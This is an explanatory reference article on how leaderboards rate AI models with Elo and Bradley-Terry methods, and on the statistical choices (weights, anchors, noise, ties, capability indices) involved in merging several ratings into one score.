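# Combining several Elo-style ratings of AI models into one score

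## What Elo-style ratings are and why one model has several

Leaderboards for AI models often publish several ratings for the same model, such as separate ratings for mathematics, coding, creative writing and questions about images. Many of these are Elo-style ratings, like those used in chess, in which the gap between two competitors' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. A reader who wants to know which model is best overall needs a single number. Different ways of combining the ratings can put different models first.

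### The Elo formula

An Elo-style rating is calculated from pairwise comparisons. On Arena, a public leaderboard formerly known as LMArena, a user types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the official rankings. The rating system turns the resulting wins, losses and ties into one number per model.

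The conversion comes from chess, where the physicist Arpad Elo worked it out for ranking players. If a competitor with rating a meets one with rating b, the first has the expected score

E(a, b) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A win counts as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0, so if ties are impossible, the expected score is the chance of winning. Competitors with equal ratings each have an expected score of ½. *Aggregating Elo Ratings* (Seven, 2026), a paper on merging a chess player's several ratings into one, also gives the formula as odds. The first competitor's expected score divided by the second's is 10^((a − b)/400), so a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds.

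| Rating lead | Odds of winning | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1.06 to 1 | 51.4% |
| 50 points | 1.33 to 1 | 57.1% |
| 100 points | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 200 points | 3.16 to 1 | 76.0% |
| 400 points | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 points | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |

When rating gaps are added, their odds multiply, so two gaps of 200 points, each worth odds of 3.16 to 1, make a gap of 400 points worth odds of 10 to 1. A gap that attracts attention can still represent modest odds. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the research group that launched the site, the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 was rated 1201 and the June version 1152. LMSYS found the difference surprising, but it corresponds to the older version winning about 57 comparisons in 100.

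It often helps to convert Elo ratings, which are logarithmic, into strengths. A rating of R corresponds to a strength of 10^(R/400), so a rating of 1200 is a strength of 1,000 and a rating of 1600 is a strength of 10,000. A competitor's expected score is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. For 1600 against 1200 that is 10,000/11,000, or 91%, as in the table. Each extra rating point multiplies strength by about 1.0058, which adds about 6 units of strength at 1200 and about 58 at 1600.

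### The Bradley-Terry model

In the classic system, ratings change after every game. If a player with rating R and expected score E scores s, the new rating is R + K(s − E), where the constant K limits how much one result can change a rating. With K = 32, a player rated 1600 who loses to one rated 1500 had an expected score of 0.64 and loses about 20 points, which the winner gains. Recent games weigh more than old ones, which suits people because they improve and decline.

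The chess method suits AI models less well than it suits chess players. Most models are static, as LMSYS pointed out, and its site already held the whole history of votes. LMSYS started with the chess method, found that the ratings varied considerably, and began recomputing them over 1,000 random orderings of the votes. In December 2023 it announced a switch to a method that doesn't depend on the order of the votes.

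That method is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor i a fixed strength s_i and supposes that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

This is the Elo formula again, with strengths in place of ratings. What changes is the way of finding the numbers. Given any set of strengths, the model assigns a probability to the entire record of wins and losses, and the fit picks the strengths that make the actual record most probable (maximum likelihood). If w_ij is the number of times i beat j, this means maximizing

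Σ w_ij · log( s_i / (s_i + s_j) )

over all ordered pairs of models. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

With two models, the rating gap follows directly from the results. If one wins 64 comparisons out of 100, its odds are 64 to 36, and 400 × log10(64/36) gives it a lead of 100 points. With three models, there may be no set of ratings that matches the results for every pair. Suppose A, B and C meet in pairs, 100 times for each pair, and A beats B 64 times, B beats C 64 times and A beats C 70 times. Taken separately, these results imply gaps of 100, 100 and 147 points, but the first two gaps would put A 200 points ahead of C. Maximum likelihood gives gaps of 83, 83 and 166, which predict 62 wins for A over B, 62 for B over C and 72 for A over C. These predictions are slightly off for each pair, but they give A 134 wins in total, the same as its actual total. In every maximum-likelihood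 Bradley-Terry fit, each model's predicted total of wins equals its actual total.

Chance could easily produce a mismatch as small as this one. A large and lasting mismatch would mean that one strength per model is not enough. Perhaps A beats C on programming questions but loses on poetry, and the record mixes the two.

Leaderboards built on human votes now usually use this statistical model. Arena-Rank, the open-source package that LMArena released for all the leaderboards it then ran, implements it. Scale AI's *Methodology* describes a leaderboard that uses the same model with paid evaluators instead of site visitors, then converts the result to an Elo scale. The model can also include extra terms for known biases. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in May 2026 the site began counting votes from comparisons it inserts into ordinary chats. Those votes favored the AI model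 on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term to the fit for each effect to keep these biases out of the ratings.

### Why the zero is arbitrary

Votes determine only the differences between models' ratings. If every strength doubles, each share s_i / (s_i + s_j) stays the same. On the rating scale, doubling adds 120 points to every model and changes no prediction. A leaderboard's builder therefore has to choose a zero, for example by holding an anchor, either one model or an average, at a chosen rating. Two leaderboards that are fitted separately can have different zeros.

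Ratings from different leaderboards can't be compared directly, even though they are all four-digit numbers in a similar range. Arena (2026) rated Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, at 1,654 for web development on June 19, 2026, and at 1,504 for text conversation on November 22. The 150-point difference is not evidence that the model builds websites better than it converses. Its lead over a model rated on both leaderboards is more informative. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model from IBM, had 1,201 for web development and 1,305 for text. Fable 5 therefore led it by 453 points in web development and 199 in text, which correspond to expected win rates of 93% and 76%. Similarly, the top rating on Arena's vision leaderboard in March 2026 was only 1,288, but that is not evidence that models handle pictures worse than text.

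### Several ratings for one model

Chess players have long had more than one rating, because the game changes with how much time they have. Seven lists leading players' classical, rapid and blitz ratings on April 19, 2026. In classical chess, Fabiano Caruana was rated 2788, 134 points above Daniil Dubov's 2654. In blitz, which is much faster, Caruana was rated 2749, 43 points below Dubov's 2792.

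AI models do a wider range of things than chess players, so they have more ratings. This reference uses "dimension" for each thing that a leaderboard rates separately; the terms used on leaderboards are arenas, categories or criteria. By November 2026 Arena had separate leaderboards for text, search, vision, documents, web development, building a web page from an image, and several kinds of image and video generation. The text leaderboard also has separate ratings for different kinds of request. In November 2025 Arena introduced eight occupational categories, including software, law and government, and medicine and healthcare. At the same time it added a category for expert-level requests, which make up 5.5% of all prompts. In February 2026 it split web development into single-page work and larger applications with many files.

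Some of Arena's numbers are not Elo-style ratings. Its agent leaderboard, which opened in June 2026, covers models that carry out tasks with tools. It draws on users' behavior, such as file downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval, rather than on preference votes alone.

Models rank differently from one category to the next. The figures below, for three current models from Google and Anthropic, come from Arena's text leaderboard on November 22, 2026, with each model's place in brackets. The overall column is based on about 9.2 million votes, the mathematics column on about 726,000 and the creative writing column on about 1.5 million.

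| Model | Text overall | Mathematics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 (2nd) | 1,537 (1st) | 1,521 (2nd) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,502 (9th) | 1,530 (2nd) | 1,492 (9th) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,502 (8th) | 1,509 (10th) | 1,525 (1st) |

The two Claude models tie in Arena's overall rating, which Arena fits directly to the text votes instead of averaging the category ratings. But Fable 5.1 is 21 points ahead in mathematics, and its successor is 33 points ahead in creative writing, so the overall rating doesn't help someone choose between them for a particular job. Meta's Muse Wonder is third in software and IT, with 1,545, but thirteenth in mathematics and twelfth in creative writing. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads overall but is not in the top fifteen in mathematics.

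Some of these gaps may be noise. Arena reports a rank spread beside each rating, which gives the best and worst place the model could hold given the margins of error. In the March 2026 vision table, the margins for the top five models were 8 to 13 points either way. With margins that size, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, which are 4 points apart in creative writing, could well be tied. The reversal between the two Claude models is harder to attribute to chance, since the gap between them shifts by 54 points from mathematics to creative writing. The corresponding win rates are still close to even, at about 53% for Fable 5.1 in mathematics and about 55% for Fable 5.2 in creative writing.

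The problem is easier to see with two invented models that have wider gaps in their ratings. The Specialist is rated 1700 on one dimension and 1300 on another, while the Generalist is rated 1550 on both. Suppose for now that the two dimensions share a scale, so 1550 means the same on each.

| Model | Ratings | Elo strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1700 and 1300 | 17,783 and 1,778 |
| Generalist | 1550 and 1550 | 7,499 and 7,499 |

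On the first dimension, the Specialist leads by 150 points and is expected to win 70% of comparisons. On the second, the Generalist leads by 250 points and is expected to win 81%. Which model ranks higher overall depends on how a leaderboard combines the ratings. The Generalist ranks higher if the leaderboard adds up each model's ratings, but the Specialist does if it adds up their Elo strengths.

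## Deciding what the single number should mean

Whether the Specialist or the Generalist should rank higher depends on what the combined number is meant to measure. People use "overall rating" to mean at least four different things.

| Target | Question | Who would ask it |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate on a known dimension | Which model is likelier to win at mathematics? | Someone choosing a model for one kind of work |
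| Random-dimension win rate | Which model is likelier to win if chance decides the kind of task? | A company that sends a mixed stream of requests to one model |
| Overall strength | How strong is the model across all the dimensions together? | The publisher of a league table, or a chess federation that wants one title for all formats |
| Underlying ability | How much general ability do the model's results point to? | A researcher who tracks progress over years or forecasts scores on a new test |

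The first target needs no combined rating. Someone who wants a model for coding should compare coding ratings. If coding is the first dimension of the running example, the Specialist is the right choice. Other ratings are useful only as extra evidence, for instance when a new model has few coding votes.

### The random-dimension win rate

Suppose dimension i comes up with probability π_i, and p_i is the first model's expected score on that dimension under the Elo formula. The random-dimension win rate is the average

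P = Σ π_i · p_i

The Specialist wins 70.3% of comparisons on the first dimension and 19.2% on the second. If both dimensions are equally likely to come up, it wins 44.8% overall, so the Generalist is the favorite. The Specialist becomes the favorite only if the first dimension comes up more than 60.3% of the time. Anyone can check this forecast by drawing tasks from the real mix and counting wins.

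No rating can always reproduce these win rates, however its builder calculates it. Seven proves this with three invented chess players.

| Player | First format | Second format | Third format |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2800 | 2400 | 2000 |
| Y | 2400 | 2000 | 2800 |
| Z | 2000 | 2800 | 2400 |

X leads Y by 400 points in the first two formats and trails by 800 in the third. If the three formats are equally likely, the Elo formula gives

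P(X beats Y) = (10/11 + 10/11 + 1/101) / 3 = 677/1111, or 60.9%

Y has the same advantage over Z, leading by 400 points in the first and third formats and trailing by 800 in the second. Z has the same advantage over X, leading by 400 in the second and third formats and trailing by 800 in the first. The favorites form a cycle, as majority votes can, so no rating C can put the favorite ahead in every pairing, because that would require C(X) > C(Y) > C(Z) > C(X).

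The cycle arises because the Elo curve flattens out. A model that trails by 400 points still wins 9% of the time, so falling another 400 points behind lowers its chance of winning by at most 9 percentage points. X trails by 800 points in one format, which hurts it only slightly more than trailing by 400 would, and leads clearly in two others. Cycles can't happen with only two equally likely dimensions, because the curve is symmetric around ½ and so the favorite is always the model whose ratings have the larger sum. They become possible if there is a third dimension or if the two are not equally likely.

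Even without a cycle, the percentages may not fit any set of ratings. Add a third model, rated 1350 on both dimensions, to the running example. The Generalist beats it 76.0% of the time, which corresponds to a 200-point lead. The Specialist beats the Generalist 44.8% of the time, which corresponds to a 37-point deficit. On a single scale, the Specialist would therefore lead the third model by 163 points and win 71.9% of their comparisons, but its random-dimension win rate against that model is 65.5%.

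A single number has to discard information about where each model's strengths lie. X, Y and Z have the same three ratings in a different order, so any rule that treats the formats alike gives them the same combined rating. That equal rating predicts a 50% win rate for pairings in which one side wins 60.9% of the time. Unequal weights can separate them, but the prediction for at least one pairing will still be wrong. More information is lost as the leaderboard grows. Twenty models form 190 pairs, each with its own win rate on a randomly chosen dimension, while twenty ratings contain only 19 independent gaps.

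A builder who wants this target can publish the whole table of pairs or each model's average win rate against a fixed set of opponents. The average is a single number, but it depends on the choice of opponents.

Real profiles are often less extreme than these. Seven compares Magnus Carlsen with Gukesh Dommaraju, whom Carlsen should beat with expected scores of 65.1% in classical chess, 69.1% in rapid and 78.3% in blitz. These average 70.83%. Seven's rule combines each player's ratings by averaging Elo strengths, and the gap between the two combined ratings gives Carlsen an expected score of 70.84%. The agreement depends on both players having fairly similar ratings in all three formats.

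### Overall strength

Seven's target is overall strength, a single Elo-scale number for how strong a player is across classical, rapid and blitz chess. The builder has decided that each format counts in its own right, so blitz skill raises the number whether or not it helps predict anything else.

No contest can test a score built for this target, because nobody plays the "overall multi-format comparison" in which Seven makes Carlsen a 70.84% favorite. The individual ratings can contain errors, but the method of combining them is a definition, which its builder has to defend by the properties of the rule and the choice of weights. Two builders can therefore disagree about the Specialist and the Generalist without either making a factual mistake.

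### One underlying ability

The fourth target treats a model's results on every dimension as noisy evidence of a single ability. The Universal Rating System (URS), which published its first list in January 2017, does this for chess. According to *Welcome to the URS™* (2017), it gives each player one rating, which estimates strength at classical chess. The system defines classical chess as games in which each player has at least two hours for the first 60 moves.

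The calculation treats rapid and blitz games as weaker evidence of classical strength, and gives faster games less weight because they are less predictable. It measures speed by the minutes a player could spend on 60 moves, so a game with three minutes plus two seconds a move counts the same as a five-minute game. Like a Bradley-Terry fit, the calculation finds all players' ratings at once, but it covers six years of results and gives old games less weight. It also estimates how much worse each player plays at rapid and blitz speeds.

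The URS team tested the single rating against the separate classical, rapid and blitz ratings of FIDE, the international chess federation. They counted how often the higher-rated player won in games from 2013 to 2016, excluding draws. The URS rating did better than the matching FIDE rating for all three types of game in every year, including 2016, whose games the team had kept out of the tuning.

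The result supports using evidence from all formats, but the two systems differ in other ways too. FIDE updates its ratings game by game instead of fitting them all at once, and some of the improvement may come from that difference. The test also ignored the size of the rating gaps.

If a player is brilliant at blitz and ordinary at classical chess, the blitz results would directly raise the player's score in a measure of overall strength. The URS uses them only to help estimate classical strength, so they should matter less as the player's classical record grows.

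For AI models, the research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests with numerical scores, into one scale of general capability. The method, called item response theory, comes from educational testing, where students may sit different exams. In Epoch AI's formula, model m has this expected score on benchmark b:

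score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b · (C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its slope. The formula has the same form as Elo's, with the benchmark as the opponent, except that benchmarks differ in slope. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. If a model improves from 140 to 150 on the index, its score should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

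Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The scale is as arbitrary as Elo's, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The top model in Epoch AI's *Models* listing for September 2026 scored 166.

Nobody sets the benchmarks' weights by hand in this approach. A benchmark has more influence on a model's score if it distinguishes well between models of about that ability. Epoch AI's index can't take Elo-style ratings as inputs because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. A leaderboard that has only Elo-style ratings would need a related statistical model, such as one that treats each rating as the underlying ability plus an error.

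In the running example, the Specialist's two ratings are 400 points apart, while the margins of error on Arena's vision leaderboard were only about 10 points. A gap that large would suggest that the two dimensions measure different abilities. If they were equally precise measurements of one ability, the Specialist's combined score would be 1500, below the Generalist's 1550.

### Evidence for a single ability in AI models

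*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, concedes that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do. It assumes a single underlying ability for simplicity, then checks how well the results fit. If one ability explained all the scores, models that did well on one benchmark would do well on the rest, and only noise would remain after subtracting that ability's effect. That ability would also predict scores on a new benchmark as well as any more detailed profile could. The correlation between benchmarks would have to hold among models of the same age, because even unrelated skills rise together if developers improve all of them every year.

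Different benchmarks rank models in largely similar orders. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. For pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was 0.68, not far below the 0.79 for pairs from the same category.

Factor analysis and principal component analysis go further and look for the combination of scores that accounts for most of the variation among models. The table compares results from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). The last column gives the share that remains after subtracting the general improvement over time.

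| Analysis | Data | Share of the first factor | Share without the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half | – |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | – |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | 77% |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, since Zhu's covers only the variation that the benchmarks have in common, but one factor is far larger than the others in every analysis. Zhu also compared the factors with those from random data of the same shape. Only the first stood out from chance, with an eigenvalue (a measure of the factor's size) of 9.53, against 1.79 for random data. The second had an eigenvalue of 0.91, against 1.57.

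Part of that factor is progress over time. In Zhu's data, adjusting for release date lowers its share by 14.9 points, though with so few models the uncertainty interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the dominant factor on an older leaderboard of open models appeared to be a proxy for their size. A number that mostly tracks age or size can rank models from different years but is less useful for choosing between two similar models released in the same month.

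Zhu also tested prediction, using four benchmarks of professional and agent work, one of which reports Elo ratings. Zhu hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and a profile of three factors explained 81%. This gain is small but statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best. With methods based on decision trees, the average predicted better than the profile. Zhu concludes that one index captures most of the differences between models and that separate scores are still worth publishing.

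The single number misses some systematic differences between models. Epoch AI found a second factor, only borderline significant, that weights agent tasks positively and vision and very hard mathematics negatively. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

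Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows such differences by recalculating a model's capability from the benchmarks in one field. A model that scores 155 overall and 160 in mathematics does as well in mathematics as a typical model that scores 160 overall. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude's advantage in software engineering lasts through most generations, while its gap in mathematics had shrunk to within a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

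Krakauer argues that models are becoming more specialized. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The 64% figure comes from only four models. Krakauer also points out that after subtracting the first component from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten correlations turn negative, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction itself would produce an average near −0.25, because each model's leftovers sum to roughly zero when five benchmarks contribute about equally to the first component.

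*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) has the largest sample, with more than 4,000 open models and six benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues used the models' answers to individual questions to compare six possible structures. They preferred a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, and rejected a general factor alone. Ranking the models by the general factor gave an order similar to the leaderboard's (rank correlation 0.86), but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. They also adjusted for who had submitted each model and how it had been tuned, so uneven abilities don't explain all of the reshuffling. The result still suggests that a single number is least reliable at the top of the table, where readers look first.

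None of these analyses establishes why a general factor exists. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one ability drives performance on very different tasks, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Both would produce similar benchmark scores. Under the contingent explanation, the single number works only while developers keep improving those abilities together, and a model built for one job could not fit the pattern. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their field, and the Specialist could be one of them.

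## Putting the ratings on a common scale

The running example assumes that a rating of 1550 means the same thing on both dimensions. Seven makes the same assumption for chess and starts from ratings "already expressed on a common Elo scale". Separately fitted leaderboards don't automatically meet this condition. Their scales can differ in zero point (the skill level that a given number represents) and in unit (the difference in skill that one point represents).

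Shifting the zero point is harmless if every dimension shifts by the same amount. If a builder adds 50 points to every rating on every dimension, Seven's rule raises every combined rating by exactly 50, and the gaps between models stay the same. But adding 50 points on only one dimension can change the final order if the rule averages strengths. A difference in unit is harder to detect and repair than a shift in the zero point.

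### Choosing the zero

Within one leaderboard, the zero point is chosen for convenience and doesn't affect the gaps between models. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) explains that Bradley and Terry made all the strengths add up to 1, while Chatbot Arena's researchers fixed the score of one model. Ameli and colleagues set the average score to zero. Pax Historia's *Pax Arena Methodology*, which describes a ranking based on blind comparisons by players of a strategy game, fixes one reference model at 0.

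The choice matters once a builder wants to compare levels across dimensions. The simplest method is to give one anchor model the same rating in every dimension, which assumes that the anchor is equally good at everything. The result can depend heavily on which model is the anchor. To match Arena's web development ratings to its text scale, a builder has to lower them all by 150 points if the anchor is Claude Fable 5, but raise them by 104 if it is Granite 4.1 8B, a difference of 254 points.

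More votes would not show which anchor is right, because voters compare two websites or two conversations, never a website with a conversation. Their votes therefore can't show whether a model is equally good at both. The zero point is set by definition, and anchoring it on Fable 5 means deciding that matching Fable 5 at web development and matching it at conversation count as equal achievements.

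Using the average of several models as the anchor reduces the effect of any one model's peculiarities, but the same models have to be used on every dimension. Suppose 20 models average 1500, and five weaker ones, which average 1300, join only the coding leaderboard. The average there falls to 1460. If the builder shifts the ratings to bring it back to 1500, every model's coding rating rises by 40 points, although none has become better at coding.

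ValueArena, a leaderboard that rates AI models on character traits such as goodness and sarcasm, anchors all its scales to the same three models. For each trait, AI judges compare pairs of answers against a short list of criteria, and a separate fit turns their verdicts into ratings. ValueArena then shifts each trait's ratings so that GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro average 1500. The formula averages whichever of the three are present, so a run missing one would have a different zero point.

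Pegging to three models assumes that their average is equally good on every trait, which is a weaker assumption than saying the same of one model. If one of the three is 90 points stronger than usual on a trait, pegging lowers every other model's rating on that trait by 30 points, while anchoring on that model alone would lower them by 90. Averaging doesn't help if all three models are strong on the same trait, which is plausible for assistants that large companies trained for similar purposes. ValueArena warns that GPT-4o is not equally "average" on goodness and on misalignment, and advises readers to treat comparisons across traits as directional only.

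A builder can test the choice of anchors by leaving out one anchor at a time and recalculating the shift. If the results agree to within the margins of error, the choice hardly matters. If they vary by 100 points, differences smaller than about 100 points between levels on different dimensions may come from the choice of anchors.

### Comparing the units

Adding a constant to one set of ratings can't align both Fable 5 and Granite, because they are 453 points apart in web development and 199 in text. The two models may really differ more in web development, or the text votes may be noisier. Either explanation is consistent with the ratings alone.

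One option is to stretch one scale until it matches the other. Epoch AI uses two anchor models to fix both the unit and the zero of its capabilities index, so the anchors have no uncertainty of their own and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. This suits an index with no natural unit, but an Elo scale has one, since 400 points mean ten-to-one odds. If a builder multiplied the web development gaps by 0.44 to put Fable 5 and Granite 199 points apart on both scales, ten-to-one odds in web development would appear as a gap of 176 points. Dividing each dimension's ratings by their standard deviation, a common step in combining test scores, also breaks the link to odds, and it removes any real difference in how widely the models' abilities vary.

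#### Noisy votes

Careless or confused judges shrink the gaps between ratings. Suppose that a fifth of votes are coin flips and the rest follow the Elo formula. A model with a true lead of 400 points would win 90.9% of comparisons without the coin flips. With them, it wins 0.8 × 90.9% + 0.2 × 50% = 82.7%, which the formula converts into a lead of 272 points.

| True gap | True win rate | Win rate with a fifth of votes random | Measured gap |
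|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 61.2% | 79 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 70.8% | 154 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 82.7% | 272 |
| 800 | 99.0% | 89.2% | 367 |

Small rating gaps shrink by about a fifth and large ones by more than half, so multiplying them all by the same number can't restore them. Even a model that always gives the better answer can't win more than 90% of the votes, so the measured gap between two models that are compared only with each other can't exceed 382 points.

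The shrinkage also depends on which models meet. If five models have true ratings spaced 100 points apart and each meets only its neighbors, the fit puts each step at 79 points and the top model 317 points above the bottom one. If the top and bottom models met only each other, the measured gap would be 272. So two leaderboards with equally careless voters can have different units because they pair models differently.

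Noise on only one dimension changes how that dimension trades off against the others. In the running example, a leaderboard that adds up the ratings ranks the Generalist first, because its 250-point lead on the second dimension is larger than the Specialist's 150-point lead on the first. If a fifth of the votes on the second dimension are coin flips, the Generalist's lead there shrinks to 188 points. If about 34% are, it shrinks to 150 and the two models tie.

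A builder can estimate the noise by planting comparisons with an obvious answer, such as a correct solution against one that someone has deliberately broken. If the broken answer wins 10% of the time, about a fifth of the votes are random. With a random share of ε and an observed win rate of p, the corrected win rate is

(p − ε/2) / (1 − ε)

The correction is sensitive to sampling error when the gap is wide. With ε = 0.2, an observed win rate of 80% implies a true gap of 338 points and 85% implies 470, so a small sampling error can shift the estimate by more than 100 points. The planted comparisons may also be easier than real ones, in which case they understate the noise. ValueArena instead gives unreliable judges less weight, but it notes that a bias shared by all the judges is still mistaken for the truth.

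The measured gap of 272 points forecasts future votes correctly, because those votes will be just as noisy. A builder needs the corrected gap of 400 points only to measure the quality of the answers rather than the outcome of votes.

#### Ties

Leaderboards also differ in how they handle ties, which made up 20.4% of the comparisons that Ameli and colleagues studied. Instead of counting a tie as half a win and half a loss, as LMSYS did, two older statistical models treat it as a third possible outcome. If s_i and s_j are the models' strengths, the Davidson model sets

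P(i wins) = s_i / (s_i + s_j + ν√(s_i · s_j))

and the Rao-Kupper model sets

P(i wins) = s_i / (s_i + ν · s_j)

In both models, ν is estimated from the data, and a larger ν means more ties. The Rao-Kupper model assumes that judges declare a tie when the difference they perceive falls below a threshold.

The choice can change a gap considerably. Suppose that one model beats another 70 times in 100, loses 10 times and ties 20 times.

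| Treatment of ties | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| Half a win and half a loss | 241 |
| Rao-Kupper model | 264 |
| Davidson model | 338 |
| Ties left out | 338 |

These figures are all correct. The 241-point gap gives the expected score, with ties worth ½, as in chess, while the 338-point gap gives the odds of winning when there is a winner. A builder should use one convention on every dimension, but even then a point may not mean the same thing on each. If ties rise to 40% and wins still outnumber losses seven to one, the half-and-half method gives a gap of 168 points instead of 241, while the Davidson model still gives 338. Ties may be more common on tasks where both models often find the one correct answer.

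Ameli and colleagues fitted 30 versions of these models to about 1.37 million comparisons among 129 chatbots. A single ν for all pairs described the ties poorly. When they let ν vary from pair to pair in the Rao-Kupper model, the typical error in the predicted number of ties for a pair fell from 103.5 to as little as 16.8. The rankings changed less than the fit did, and the top chatbots' places were more stable across the versions than those of lower-ranked ones.

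All four methods in the table put the same model first, but that doesn't mean their scores share the same unit. The rankings changed more with another extension, which lets the amount of noise differ between pairs of models. The unit in that version is arbitrary, because multiplying every score by the same number and adjusting the noise to match leaves all predictions unchanged. Ameli and colleagues therefore had to add a constraint to fix the unit. Even then, the gap between two scores isn't enough to calculate the odds that one model beats the other, because the odds also depend on how noisy that pair is.

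### Converting scores that are not Elo ratings

Some leaderboards combine measurements that did not come from comparisons between models. Arena did this when it launched its agent leaderboard in June 2026. Each session randomly assigns one AI model to direct the work, and Arena recorded five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether praise outnumbered complaints
- whether the model carried out corrections successfully
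- how many further commands it needed to recover from an error
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist

For each signal, Arena estimated how much better a model's average outcome was than that of a baseline, typically an equal mix of all the models. The headline score, called net improvement, was the average of these differences:

net improvement = average over signals of (model's outcome − baseline outcome)

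In June the scores ran from 10.7% for GPT-5.5 at high effort to −25.1% for Grok 4.3, as Arena reported.

The same gap on this scale can correspond to different odds ratios. GPT-5.5 led the next model, a version of Claude Opus 4.7, by 1.2 percentage points. With success rates of 51.2% and 50%, the better model's odds of success would be 1.05 times the other's. With rates of 98.7% and 97.5%, they would be almost twice the other's. The average also depends on how Arena scales the number of recovery commands, the only one of the five outcomes that isn't recorded as a success or failure.

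On November 18, 2026, Arena announced the Agent Arena Index, whose scores look like Elo ratings. Arena's agent rankings also include the Alignment Index, which it introduced in October to measure how well models act in line with human intent. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 first on November 22, with 1,487 points against 1,380 for Claude Opus 5.5. It lists ratings for four signals: task completion, praise versus complaint, steerability and reliability with commands. On task completion alone, Fable 5.2 had 1,338 points, 8 behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 4 ahead of Opus 5.5, so most of its overall lead over Opus 5.5 must come from other signals.

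The 107-point lead can't be read as the 65% win rate that the Elo formula would give, even though the scores fall in a familiar range. The page doesn't give a conversion formula, and the scores are still based on separate estimates for each signal, not on contests between two agents.

A percentage of successes can become an Elo-style score that does keep a link to odds. If a model succeeds on a share p of tasks, the builder can use

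score = 400 × log10( p / (1 − p) ) + constant

A model with an 80% success rate then leads one with 60% by 170 points, which corresponds to odds of 2.67 to 1. If both attempt the same task and their successes are independent, only the first succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%, and only the second with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. The ratio is again 2.67 to 1, so the gap gives the odds that the first model is the one that succeeds when exactly one does. On real tasks the successes are rarely independent, because some tasks are easy for both models and others are hard for both. Averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty shrinks the gap, much as noisy votes do.

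The conversion can also run in the other direction. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, used to include an Elo-style result from GDPval-AA, a test of knowledge work, beside the percentage scores in its Intelligence Index. The firm removed it from version 5 of the index on October 27, 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GDPval-AA among additional evaluations.

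An average of percentages can't take in a rating such as 1500 directly. A simple conversion chooses a lowest rating L and a highest rating U and stretches the range between them over 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (R − L) / (U − L)

With L = 1000 and U = 2000, for example, a 200-point lead becomes 20 points. Someone who knows L and U can still recover the odds from that component. If the component has a weight of 10% in an index, those 20 points add 2 points to the total, as would a lead of 20 percentage points on another test with the same weight. A 2-point gap in the total could come from either, so it doesn't correspond to particular odds. For the same reason, the one-point gap in version 5 between Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and GPT-6 Astra (57) can't be converted into a win rate.

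Another conversion replaces each rating with the expected win rate against a fixed opponent. Against an opponent rated 1500 on both dimensions, the Specialist wins 76% of comparisons on one dimension and 24% on the other, an average of 50%, while the Generalist wins 57% on each. These percentages are easy to interpret, but the result depends on which opponent is chosen, and very strong models all score close to 100%.

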